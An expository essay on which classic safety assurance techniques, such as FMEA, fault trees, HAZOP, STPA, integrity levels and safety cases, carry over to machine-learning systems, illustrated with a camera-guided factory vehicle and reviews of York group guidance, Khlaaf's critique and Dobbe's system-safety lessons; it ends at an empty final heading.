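# Reusing established safety assurance practice for AI-based systems: which techniques transfer and which do not

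## Safety assurance before machine learning: faults, hazards and the main techniques

Safety assurance means producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Aircraft, railways, cars, nuclear plants and medical devices depend on it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, date the discipline to around 1950, when engineers had to deal with the risks of space flight and some military technology. It has worked well in aviation. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

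Engineers now want to use machine learning in systems of this kind, but disagree over how much established practice they can reuse. Both sides take for granted terms and techniques that are mostly decades old.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", so a safe system can still carry some risk. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and tolerable risk as the amount that a society accepts in a given context (Fowler, 2022, *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*). For example, the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service.

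### From fault to harm

An autonomous vehicle carries goods across a factory floor. A camera on the front sends pictures to an onboard computer, where a neural network marks the people in each picture. Control software applies the brakes when someone is in the way.

A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm. Here the obvious hazard is that the vehicle is moving towards a person and no longer has room to stop. Leveson and Thomas (2018) warn in the *STPA Handbook* that analysts often list "brake failure" as a hazard when it is only a possible cause of one. They also distinguish the hazard from the loss that may follow, because the loss depends partly on things the designer cannot control. On the factory floor, for example, the person may look up and step aside.

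*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) defines widely used terms for the chain of causes that leads to the hazard. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the event in which the system's service becomes incorrect. Suppose a solder joint in the vehicle's brake controller cracks. The crack is the fault, and it may lie dormant for weeks while the two sides still touch. Then vibration opens the joint, the controller holds a wrong value (the error), and the brakes do not come on when the software commands them (the failure). If a person is ahead at that moment, the vehicle is in a hazardous state. Engineers can interrupt this chain at any step, and much of safety engineering consists of finding good places to do so.

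In this vocabulary, a system can also fail while complying with its specification, if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was supposed to do.

### Two kinds of fault and two kinds of evidence

A random hardware fault is a physical fault that appears at an unpredictable time, such as a worn part or a flipped memory bit. In the vehicle, a stray particle might flip one bit in the memory that holds the neural network's parameters. IEC 61508 attributes random failures to hardware degradation. Morgan (2018), in a message to an engineers' mailing list titled *Systematic and random error in systems*, called that wording incomplete and gave the example of stray photons that upset a memory bit. Engineers can't predict when a given vehicle will have such a fault, but across many vehicles the faults occur steadily enough to calculate a rate by dividing their number by the hours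 of operation. The usual unit is the FIT (failures in time), which is one failure per billion hours. If a factory group runs 1,000 vehicles for 5,000 hours a year each, and each vehicle has a chip rated at 50 FIT, the group should expect one such failure about every four years.

A systematic fault comes from the specification, the design, the data or the process, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. For example, if the specification gives the stopping distance of an empty vehicle, every vehicle of that design will brake too late under a full load, whatever its age. A measured failure rate means little here because it depends on how often the vehicles run fully loaded, and a test fleet that ran empty for a million hours would record no failures from this fault.

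According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, by the safety consultancy exida, the standards committee decided to count random failures in the probability calculations and leave out systematic ones. The committee reasoned that changing a design or procedure would remove a systematic fault permanently, which assumes that every fix is completely effective. Instead of a failure rate for systematic faults, engineers offer evidence of rigorous development: design reviews, coding standards, independent checks, and tests that trace back to requirements. This evidence is about how people built the system, and whether a careful process has left few faults is a matter of judgement.

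The distinction also determines how much redundancy helps. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 10⁻³. If the system fails only when both amplifiers fail, and the two failures are independent, its failure probability is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. Running two copies of the same faulty software does not reduce the risk in this way, because both fail on the same input. Engineers call this a common cause failure, in which supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. A shared power supply can also cause one. Even if only one amplifier failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the other amplifier, the pair fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, roughly ten times the figure calculated by assuming independence.

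*Technical Requirements for Safety-Related Systems* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, describes systematic and common cause failures as the limiting factor on what safety systems can achieve. One defence is diversity, where the second channel uses a different technology or programming language from the first. According to the article, diversity is unlikely to help much with software, because most mistakes are in the specification, which both channels share.

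### The main techniques and what each assumes

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from a system's parts. The analyst lists every part, the ways it can fail, and the effect of each failure on the system. Vesely and colleagues apply it to their two amplifiers. About 90 percent of amplifier failures are open circuits, which leave the other amplifier working. Short circuits account for 5 percent and cause the whole system to fail. The last 5 percent comes from 28 rare modes, which Vesely and colleagues treat as equally critical to be cautious. The probabilities of the critical modes in the two amplifiers then add up to 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 200 times the 10⁻⁶ that simple multiplication gave. FMEA considers failures one at a time and depends on the analyst knowing the failure modes, and Vesely and colleagues concede that anyone can realistically consider only a limited number of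 them.

Fault tree analysis starts from the hazard and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. For example, if the factory vehicle had a second sensor as a backup to the camera, it would fail to stop for a person when the brakes failed, OR when the camera channel AND the second sensor both failed. With probabilities *b*, *c* and *s* for the three failures, the probability of the top event is roughly *b* + *cs*. The product *cs* is correct only if the two channels fail independently, and the estimate is of little use unless someone has measured the three probabilities. Leveson and Thomas add that the events must be stochastic, meaning that a probability distribution can describe them. In their view, software and human operators do not meet that condition.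 A fault tree also leaves out any cause that the analysts did not think of.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to each function or flow in a design. For the function "report people ahead", "no" means that the vehicle never reports a person who is there, "late" means that it reports the person after the last chance to brake, and "more" might mean that it reports a person who is not there. The team then asks what could cause each deviation and where it could lead. HAZOP is exploratory, so it depends less than FMEA on a catalogue of known failures. It does need a clear statement of the intended behaviour, so that the team can identify deviations from it. It also relies on the team being able to trace a known chain of events from the deviation to the harm.

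Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for a different sort of accident, in which every part can work exactly as designed. Thomas calls these component interaction accidents. On the Mars Polar Lander, for example, sensors on the legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. The software requirements did not mention this expected behaviour, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

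An STPA analyst first defines the losses and hazards, then draws the control structure, which shows who or what commands each process and what feedback they receive. The analyst next looks for unsafe control actions, and finally works out scenarios that would explain them. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four types of unsafe action: a necessary command is missing, an unsafe command is given, a command comes too early or too late, or a command stops too soon or lasts too long. For the factory vehicle, releasing the brakes while the person is still in front is an example of the last type. STPA drops the assumption that accidents begin with a failure, but it still assumes that the analyst can draw the control structure correctly and say in which circumstances each command is unsafe.

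An integrity level is a grade that sets how strictly engineers must develop a safety function and how often it may fail. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The car industry uses a scale from ASIL A up to ASIL D, and aviation uses design assurance levels from DAL E up to DAL A. Fowler reproduces the SIL bands from the standard, and they are listed below with the hourly rates also converted to FIT.

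| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | The same in FIT | Probability of dangerous failure on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 to 10 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The hourly column applies to functions that work continuously or often, and the last column to those that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown. Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues calculate in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* that one dangerous failure in 10⁹ hours is one in about 114,000 years. Engineers can calculate whether a hardware design falls within its band, but for software the level determines which development techniques they should use. The approach to software assumes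 that a stricter process leaves fewer systematic faults and that the specification used to check the software is complete and correct. Fowler also points out that analysing how a safety function fails cannot establish that the risk is tolerable, because a function that never fails may still do too little to reduce it.

Finally, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. For the factory vehicle, engineers might claim that the risk of a collision is tolerable on a particular floor at a particular speed, divide that into claims about the brakes, sensors and software, and support each one with analyses and test results. The argument relies on the engineers knowing the use and the environment, and on neither changing much from what they described. McDermid and colleagues illustrate this with a humanoid robot.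 In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so designers must limit its force. On a factory floor, the danger is mainly to the staff who maintain the robot, and the best protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work on it.

### Harm with nothing broken

Safety engineers traditionally concentrated on failures and implicitly assumed that a system which works as intended is safe. Autonomy has made that assumption hard to keep. Safety of the intended function (SOTIF) means safety from harm caused by a function's limits when nothing has broken, and the car industry now has a standard for it, ISO 21448. For example, low sun through an open loading door can make a camera useless for a few seconds, even though the camera has not failed in the sense that FMEA uses. SOTIF work complements the older analysis of failures, and it relies on an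 operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the factory vehicle, these might be indoor lighting, a dry floor, walking speed and adults on foot.

This kind of harm is a central concern with learned models. A programmer writes ordinary software to meet a specification, whereas in machine learning a training program adjusts a model's numerical parameters, often millions or billions of them, to reduce a "loss function" that measures the model's errors on a set of examples. For the vehicle's neural network, the examples would be factory pictures with the people marked. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) notes that medical device regulation generally treats the result as software, large parts of which were generated from data by other software.

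The specification is therefore only partial. Engineers can write "detect every person within ten metres", but nobody can define a person in terms of pixels, so the training examples have to supply the rest of the specification. It is also hard to say what the examples cover. The National Academies point out that every picture is quite far from every other when measured in raw pixels, and that developers often train on data collected for some other purpose. Even a model with zero loss on its training examples is not guaranteed to perform well on new ones.

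Medical AI systems have gone wrong without any component failing. Examples listed by Petersen and colleagues include a system that diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patient traits and hospital process data, almost regardless of the X-ray, and a melanoma detector that responded to surgeons' ink marks on the skin. The National Academies compare the 5 percent error rate considered excellent on ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, with the failure rates of around 10⁻⁹ that standards require for critical functions. Their committee considers it essentially impossible to close that gap through statistical learning alone. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the first is per picture and the second is usually per hour, and many wrong outputs do no harm. Still, at a 5 percent error rate, a camera that takes ten pictures a second would produce 1,800 wrong outputs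 an hour.

A model error is a wrong output from a learned model whose hardware and code are working as designed. In the factory, a worker crouches beside a pallet to read a label. The training images contain hardly anyone in that position, and the network does not mark the worker as a person. The vehicle keeps moving, even though its memory is intact and its software does what its programmers wrote.

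A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, as Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues note, and in that respect this error resembles a systematic fault in the older scheme. It is not a random hardware fault, since nothing physical has changed. But there is no faulty line of code to correct, and exactly the same picture will probably never occur again. Similar pictures will occur, and the network will get some of them right. Developers therefore report its performance as a percentage, much as they would for parts that wear out, although wear does not cause these errors.

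## The case for carrying established practice over

Some safety engineers expect most established practice to carry over to AI-based systems, even though model errors fit badly into the older scheme of random and systematic faults. In *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2019) hold that the principles of classical safety processes apply to autonomous systems, meaning systems that can operate without human control. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) state more firmly that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes". Both papers come from a University of York group that has also published step-by-step guidance for engineers.

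Everyone in this group would keep the existing safety process as the basis and add to it wherever autonomy or machine learning causes a problem that it can't handle. Their argument has four premises: the AI is only one part of a system, hazards belong to the system as a whole, the computer that runs the AI is ordinary hardware, and engineers already know the methods.

### One part of a larger machine

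The factory vehicle has wheels, a motor, a battery, brakes and a brake controller, and the neural network only marks people in pictures. If a solder joint in the brake controller cracks, the vehicle fails to stop for the same reason an older vehicle would, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is as useful for analysing that fault as it was in older vehicles.

*The Safety of Autonomy* describes an autonomous system as a loop of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. For example, measuring air pressure with a barometer is sensing, and calculating altitude from that pressure is understanding. Engineers can build the understanding and deciding steps from conventional components, machine learning or both. They can therefore apply a special process to the learned parts of a design and use conventional processes for the rest.

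Autonomy is also older than modern machine learning. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues give the example of the Docklands Light Railway in London, one of several autonomous rail systems with good safety records. They explain that these systems were manageable because barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls train movements. A factory floor where people walk about has neither. The railway is good evidence that conventional methods can work without a human driver, but it is weak evidence about open environments and no evidence about learned models.

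A designer can also use one part of a system to make up for a weakness in another. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, give the example of an office robot whose object detector sometimes misses translucent walls. Their remedy is to add a different type of sensor, and engineers have long used this kind of remedy for unreliable parts. It depends on someone discovering that translucent walls are a problem.

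### Hazards belong to the whole system

A vehicle that is moving towards a person and can no longer stop in time is in a hazardous state, whether the cause is a tired driver, a cracked joint or a neural network. Analysts can therefore list the hazards before anyone has chosen the technology. Guidance from the University of York, *Identifying Hazardous System Behaviour*, takes this approach for road vehicles. The analyst writes a functional description of the vehicle's behaviour, looks systematically for possible deviations from it, and then checks which could be hazardous in which operating scenarios.

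Hawkins and colleagues describe each hazardous scenario in a fixed form, giving what the system is doing, the relevant state of its surroundings, and the decision it makes. For example, a robot is following its planned path, there is an object in the way, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. They leave out what the robot "believes" about its surroundings because they regard a wrong belief as only a hypothetical cause of the failure. On this view, a network's failure to detect a crouching worker is, like a cracked solder joint, a cause that the analyst has to trace to a hazard.

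To produce these scenarios, the analyst compares the real state of the world with the system's belief about it for each decision, and works out the result of every available option. If an object is in the robot's path, carrying on leads to a collision whether or not the robot has detected it, so better perception alone would not remove the hazard. Stopping may obstruct other people. False alarms can also do harm. For example, a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who is not there may be hit from behind.

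None of this requires looking inside the network, and it helps show which model errors matter. If the factory vehicle's network mistakes a pallet for a crate, the vehicle will probably still stop or steer around it. This is perhaps the firmest of the four premises, but it doesn't establish how often the network will make the errors that do matter, or in which pictures. Tracing the causes can also take a great deal of work. The York guidance mentions one analysis that found over 1,000 separate causal factors behind unsafe control actions.

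### Familiar hardware and familiar methods

A neural network runs on processors and memory chips, which can develop random faults like any other hardware. McDermid, Jia and Habli remark in parentheses that hardware failure "should be addressed by conventional safety processes".

The case for carrying established practice over seems fully right for the brake controller. For the chip that runs the network, existing data on how often bits flip should carry over, because a memory cell behaves the same way whatever number it holds. But only experiments on such networks can show how a flipped bit changes the network's output.

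In *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems*, a large review of the research literature, Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues (2022) point out that safety practitioners do not usually know much about AI, and that training people in both fields is hard and slow. A team that has run HAZOP meetings for twenty years can start using the method on an autonomous vehicle next week, and its regulator will know how to read the results. Silva Neto and colleagues want methods that would let practitioners work on AI much as they now work under IEC 61508 and the railway standard EN 50129.

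The review proposes, as future research, a catalogue of the ways AI models fail, based on the list of hardware failure modes in EN 50129. For a neural network, the catalogue would include lost connections between neurons, wrong weights (the network's numerical parameters) and unsuitable training data. Analysts could then carry out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of a network much as they usually do, by taking the failure modes from a list.

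Familiarity makes a method easier to use, but it is not evidence that the method works. A team can easily fill in a worksheet they know well and still fail to consider a worker crouching beside a pallet.

Together, the premises make a strong case for keeping the overall process, the hazard list for the whole system and the analysis of conventional parts. They do not establish that the older techniques can find a learned model's errors or put a limit on how often those errors occur, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

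### A classic technique applied to the learning process

Pereira and Thomas (2020), in *Challenges of Machine Learning Applied to Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, come closer to the learned model by analysing how people develop it. Cyber-physical systems are machines in which software controls physical processes. Pereira and Thomas divide model development into five stages and ask what could go wrong in each that would make the finished system unsafe. The abstract describes the method only as "a classic technique of safety engineering", and the worked example is an autonomous transport vehicle on a factory floor.

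They end up with 22 entries, which they call hazards. The table has one from each stage.

| Stage | Number of entries | Example of an entry | Illustration for the camera-guided vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 5 | Incomplete definition of data | Nobody writes down that the pictures must include people crouching |
| Data management | 5 | Quality deficiencies | The people labelling the pictures overlook workers half hidden behind racks |
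| Model development | 6 | Performance measure mismatch | Most pictures contain no people, so a network that misses many of them still scores well on overall accuracy |
| Testing and verification | 2 | Non-representative distribution | There are plenty of test pictures, but nearly all come from the day shift |
| Deployment | 4 | Differences in computation platforms | The network runs more slowly on the vehicle than on the server where engineers trained it, and the brakes come on late |

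Other entries concern datasets that are too small, biased or irrelevant, models that do not suit the task, and systems that go on learning in service. The entry on wrong objective functions is the most worrying in one respect. An objective function defines the goal of training, and Pereira and Thomas point out that a wrong one leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. For example, if engineers also trained the vehicle to choose its own route and rewarded it only for fast deliveries, the reward would not encourage it to keep its distance from people.

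The analysis follows several mistakes from the stage where people make them to the stage where they do damage. If a team chooses a poor performance measure while writing the requirements, the mistake takes effect when the team trains the model to meet that measure. A badly chosen limit for acceptable outputs may cause no trouble until deployment, when the monitoring fails to catch a wrong answer. Gaps in the test plan also appear twice, under requirements and under testing. The 22 entries therefore describe fewer than 22 separate problems. But safety engineers are used to tracing a cause to its later effects, and they can do that here without understanding the network's parameters.

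Strictly speaking, most of the entries are causes of hazards rather than hazards themselves. For example, a small dataset may produce a network that fails to detect a person, and the vehicle may then enter a hazardous state. Pereira and Thomas concede that an uninterpretable model may not be a hazard, but they keep the entry because interpretability helps people see where a model fails.

Nearly all the entries are also systematic faults. Component failure is mentioned only in passing, in the entry on differences between the operating environment and the training data, where the failure of a subsystem that feeds the model is one possible cause. The entry on error rates is a different kind of exception, because Pereira and Thomas regard some probability of failure as intrinsic to a learned model, however well it is built. Developers can estimate the rate, but the estimate has only a statistical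 guarantee, and the rate in operation may differ.

The list is good evidence that a classic technique can organise what people know about how machine learning goes wrong, but much weaker evidence that it can make a system safe. Silva Neto and colleagues describe the list as non-exhaustive and say that Pereira and Thomas do not explore techniques for assuring the AI's safety. Many of the entries, such as unrepresentative data and bias, are also standard concerns in machine learning, so the list alone cannot show whether using the safety technique revealed anything that a good machine learning engineer would have missed.

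### What the 2022 review makes of these papers

Silva Neto and colleagues single out random hardware faults as the best candidate for reuse and credit McDermid, Jia and Habli with deepening the analysis of them. The 2019 paper does not really support that credit, because its remark about hardware failure leaves the subject to conventional processes. The paper is mainly about the difficulties of assuring autonomous systems. It stresses the limits of classical analysis and proposes a framework that uses machine learning itself to provide some of the evidence.

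Elsewhere in the review, Silva Neto and colleagues cite McDermid and his co-authors on quite different matters, including the need for plausible failure modes for AI models and the gap between what a system should do, what it does and what people perceive it to do. Silva Neto and colleagues connect this gap with incomplete specifications and systematic failures, which have little to do with worn parts or flipped bits.

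They describe Pereira and Thomas as recommending that ordinary safety techniques be used together with techniques specific to AI, a recommendation that does not single out hardware. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues cite the same paper for nearly the opposite purpose, including it among works that show how AI software has trouble complying with safety standards in areas such as specification, design, testing and verification.

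The claim about hardware may well be correct anyway. The best argument for it, which depends on neither paper, is that the chips are the same. The claim still needs its own evidence, and Silva Neto and colleagues list the safety of AI implemented in hardware among the subjects that need more research.

The review is also cautious about existing processes. IEC 61508 and EN 50129 use a V-shaped process, in which engineers break the requirements down step by step and then test the parts and the whole against them. The review cites arguments that this is insufficient for AI, partly because a system that learns in service can undermine the safety argument accepted before it entered service. Read as a whole, the review supports reuse with substantial additions, as do the York papers.

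### What the York group keeps and what it adds

*The Safety of Autonomy* keeps the search for single points of failure, where the failure of one part is enough to bring down the system. It keeps safety cases, and it models its overall process on ARP 4754A, an established guide to developing civil aircraft. To these it adds five processes, each with its own acronym:

- SACE covers the safety of the autonomous system as a whole.
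- AMLAS covers the parts that use machine learning, from their requirements and training data through to deployment.
- SAUS looks for errors in the system's picture of its surroundings.
- SADA looks for decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect.
- SOCA asks whether the system is ethically and socially acceptable.

SAUS covers the case where the factory vehicle does not register a crouching worker, and SADA covers the case where it registers the worker but tries to squeeze past. SAUS uses a modified HAZOP. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous System Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts HAZOP in this way to address the effects of the environment on sensors and the failure modes of machine learning, and illustrates the method with a partial analysis of a road vehicle.

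Engineers have used AMLAS more widely than SACE. *The Safety of Autonomy* describes its use on a satellite system that detects wildfires, where an error in a fire's reported size or location could endanger firefighters. Another team, which included none of AMLAS's developers, applied it to an emergency braking system meant to protect pedestrians. These examples show that engineers can follow the process and produce a safety case, but not how many accidents the resulting systems have in service.

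The York group issued version 1.1 of SACE in July 2026. Hawkins and colleagues assume that users already have a system safety process, and they describe SACE as a set of modifications, enhancements and additions to that process, so it can't replace one. They don't prescribe a particular process, but engineers must identify safety requirements at several levels of the design, trace each one back to the level above, allocate them to components, verify them at every level and look for common cause failures throughout. SASWG, a British working group on autonomous systems, took a similar approach in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V2* (2020), which concentrates on autonomy and leaves general safety engineering to existing practice.

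Hawkins and colleagues outline a safety argument and colour the parts that autonomy changes most. The uncoloured parts would belong in the safety case for any system. Much of the coloured material concerns the system's surroundings. A conventional machine often has a human operator who can handle unexpected situations, but an autonomous one must handle them itself, so its designers need to describe where it will work much more carefully. For an office robot, "door" is too vague because some sensors cannot detect a translucent door. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, "people" is too vague because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety.

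Hawkins and colleagues accept that no description can list every scenario on a city street, but they ask for evidence that the list is as complete as possible. They also add a stage for operation outside the intended conditions. One of their examples is a farm robot approved for rain but not for snow, which has no clear way to tell when it should stop as rain turns to sleet.

The older techniques appear by name in the stage on hazardous failures. Analysts use HAZOP while the design is still abstract, then FMEA, perhaps with fault trees, once they know the components. Hawkins and colleagues suggest new guide words for HAZOP, including "erroneous but credible" for information that is wrong but believable. Analysts still have to know the conditions in which the components perform badly.

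The first version of SACE came out in July 2022. According to its change history, the main changes since then are to the verification stage, and the rest are minor. The division between inherited and new practice has therefore stayed much the same for four years. This may be because it has worked well in practice, or because too few people have used SACE to find its weak points.

Hawkins and colleagues leave some of the hardest questions out of scope. They assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, and they cover only the work done before a system enters service, for one system at a time. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues say that their approach is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs, and that the long-established model of fault, error and failure needs reconsidering for autonomous systems and machine learning.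 The second point is a large concession, because FMEA and fault tree analysis both depend on tracing how failures lead to harm.

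## The case against: limits of failure-based techniques and calls for new methods

Some critics of reuse think engineers have applied the wrong established techniques to AI. They would replace techniques that analyse parts with ones that analyse whole systems. Many of the replacements are also decades old. Other critics think learned components, and especially systems that keep learning in service, need methods that safety engineers don't have yet.

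### Khlaaf's argument, premise by premise

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) is the most direct criticism of FMEA and fault trees. Khlaaf wrote the paper in March 2023 for the security company Trail of Bits and posted it on a preprint server in June 2026. She criticizes AI researchers and auditors who had borrowed these techniques to examine learned models and their data. Her concern is more with general-purpose models such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion than with vehicles or robots.

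Khlaaf argues that failure-based techniques don't suit learned models. Engineers developed the techniques to analyse random failures in hardware, where they know what each part should do, how often it fails on average and how long a repair takes. Nobody has figures of this kind for a learned model.

The history of FMEA doesn't fit this premise well. Under the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), analysts who have no failure rates assign each failure mode one of five qualitative levels, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely", and rank it by that level and the severity of its effect. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which put the agency off quantitative analysis. It relied on FMEA and other qualitative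 methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Fault trees can also be used qualitatively, and Vesely and colleagues cover this use in their handbook alongside the calculations. For the factory vehicle, the tree shows without any probabilities that failed brakes alone are enough to cause a collision and that a failed camera with a working backup is not.

This reply only partly succeeds. The 1980 standard defines its five levels as shares of an item's overall probability of failure, with "frequent" meaning more than 20 percent, so an analyst who chooses a level is still estimating a number. NASA came to value quantitative analysis after Challenger, so its earlier practice shows that engineers can use FMEA without failure rates but is weak evidence that they should. The Department of Defense applied the 1980 procedure to functional as well as hardware failures, but expressly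 excluded software.

Khlaaf's next premise is that software fails systematically. Her example is a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. She writes that measuring such failures as if they were random is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design mistakes behind them.

Few safety engineers would dispute the first half of that. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, also says that engineers can't estimate the reliability of software the way they estimate that of hardware. But they can ask what would happen if a part gave a wrong output without asking how often it will. In one of Khlaaf's own examples, a faulty calculation in a vehicle's planning software produces the value "not a number", which reaches the speed limit, and the vehicle accelerates out of control. An analyst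 could find this hazard with an ordinary FMEA worksheet by going through the planning software's outputs and asking what the vehicle would do with a meaningless speed limit, though the worksheet would not reveal the arithmetic that caused it. Pereira and Thomas likewise needed no failure rates for their 22 entries.

She then argues that learned models are even less suitable than ordinary software because they are larger, more complex and non-deterministic. It is doubtful that learned models are non-deterministic in general. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), which otherwise supports the critics, describes a neural network as a deterministic function whose behaviour on new inputs is uncertain. General-purpose language models do usually vary their answers, but only because the software that runs them picks at random among likely words.

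Even so, determinism does little to help an analyst fill in the worksheet, which needs a list of the ways each part can fail. Silva Neto and colleagues would put "wrong weights" on that list, but nobody can look at one weight among millions and tell that it is wrong. The analyst can instead treat the whole network as a single part, with failure modes such as "misses a person" and "reports a person who is not there". The team can then work out what each error would lead to, but not which people the network will miss. Khlaaf seems to be right on this point.

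Khlaaf's last premise is that techniques focused on parts miss emergent harm, which arises from interactions among parts, people and surroundings. She also counts harm from a system that does exactly what its makers intended as a safety problem. Supporters of reuse mostly accept this, and the York group starts from whole-system hazards for much the same reason. FMEA was never meant to be sufficient on its own, as Khlaaf acknowledges when she describes it as one technique within a broader framework.

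All four premises concern the behaviour of software and models, so they do not apply to hardware such as the vehicle's brake controller or the chip that runs its network. Khlaaf's own framework includes FMEA for hardware components, and she notes that engineers use it with fault trees to determine integrity levels for control equipment. Her paper therefore gives no reason to reject the 2022 review's claim that random hardware faults are the best candidate for reuse.

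### The framework she prefers

Khlaaf would build on MIL-STD-882E. A team that follows it looks for hazards across the whole system, including its software, users and intended environment. The team rates each hazard by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and probability. It first tries to eliminate each hazard through design. If that isn't feasible, it changes the design to reduce the risk, then adds protective devices, then warnings, and relies on signs, procedures and training only when nothing better is available.

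For software, the Department of Defense replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over the hardware. In the factory, a worker the software fails to detect could die, so the severity is catastrophic. If nobody can step in before the collision, the software also has the highest degree of control. The team must then analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety.

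Khlaaf also proposes an operational design domain for AI systems of every kind. For each intended use, assessors consider five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as race and age, and the assets at stake. One of her sample hazards is a skin cancer classifier that misses tumours on darker skin because its training data did not represent such skin properly. Another is the lasting distress that workers may suffer from labelling hateful material for training. An FMEA of the finished model would be unlikely to identify the second hazard, because the harm occurs before the model is finished.

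Developers who choose this framework can still use the techniques Khlaaf criticises. The Department of Defense gives fault tree analysis and a form of FMEA as its examples of analytical techniques a contractor might name in a safety plan. Her objection is to using them alone or on the wrong object.

Another weakness of her framework is that it ranks hazards by severity and likelihood, yet she treats working out the likelihood as an open problem beyond the scope of her paper. MIL-STD-882E allows verbal levels such as "remote" when there are no data, so an assessor can still rank hazards. But the 1980 procedure for FMEA allows nearly the same thing, so anyone who accepts an unmeasured "remote" for a hazard has little reason to reject one for a failure mode.

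Khlaaf also does not expect established software practice to transfer in full, for two reasons. First, assessors struggle to set a tolerable level of risk for failures that are new and hard to quantify. Second, several methods that give engineers confidence in ordinary software don't carry over to learned models. These include static analysis (examining code without running it), formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) and comprehensive testing.

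### Leveson's lessons applied to AI

Khlaaf relies on Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) for the claim that reliable components are not enough. Dobbe takes seven lessons from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* and works out what each would mean for AI.

| Leveson's lesson, in brief | Dobbe's advice for AI systems |
|---|---|
| Reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system, including the people and institutions around the model |
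| A chain of events does not explain a complex accident | Set technical, organisational and legal limits on the system, and decide who enforces each one |
| There may be better ways to understand risk than through probabilities | Write down the system's goals, what it can change, what it can observe and what it assumes about the process it controls |
| Operators' mistakes come from their working environment | Keep the understanding of designers, operators and affected people in line |
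| Reliable software may still be unsafe | Include the software, and the organisations it depends on, in the hazard analysis |
| Systems drift towards higher risk | Use audits, investigations and reporting systems to notice the drift |
| Blame gets in the way of safety | Make it safe for people to report problems |

Dobbe illustrates the second lesson with a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot when a tractor-trailer crossed the highway in front of it. The car did not brake, and its driver died. US investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing its path, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Both findings concern the system's design rather than a broken part. Dobbe proposes either making the vision system able to detect such predictable events or restricting its use to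 situations where its errors can't create a hazard.

His example for the third lesson is further from traditional safety engineering. Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk classification system. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that officials would have seen the danger if their picture of the process had included what a false accusation does to a family's finances and health. They could then have set limits on the system and given families a proper way to contest its decisions.

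Both cases are good evidence that serious harm can have causes outside the model, but weaker evidence that a system-level analysis would have prevented it, because Dobbe knew how each had ended. He warns about hindsight bias in accident investigations. He also calls it naive to think that the strategies in his chapter can be applied straightforwardly, since AI systems are so flexible that engineers struggle to describe what they control and how they might fail.

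### The call for new methods

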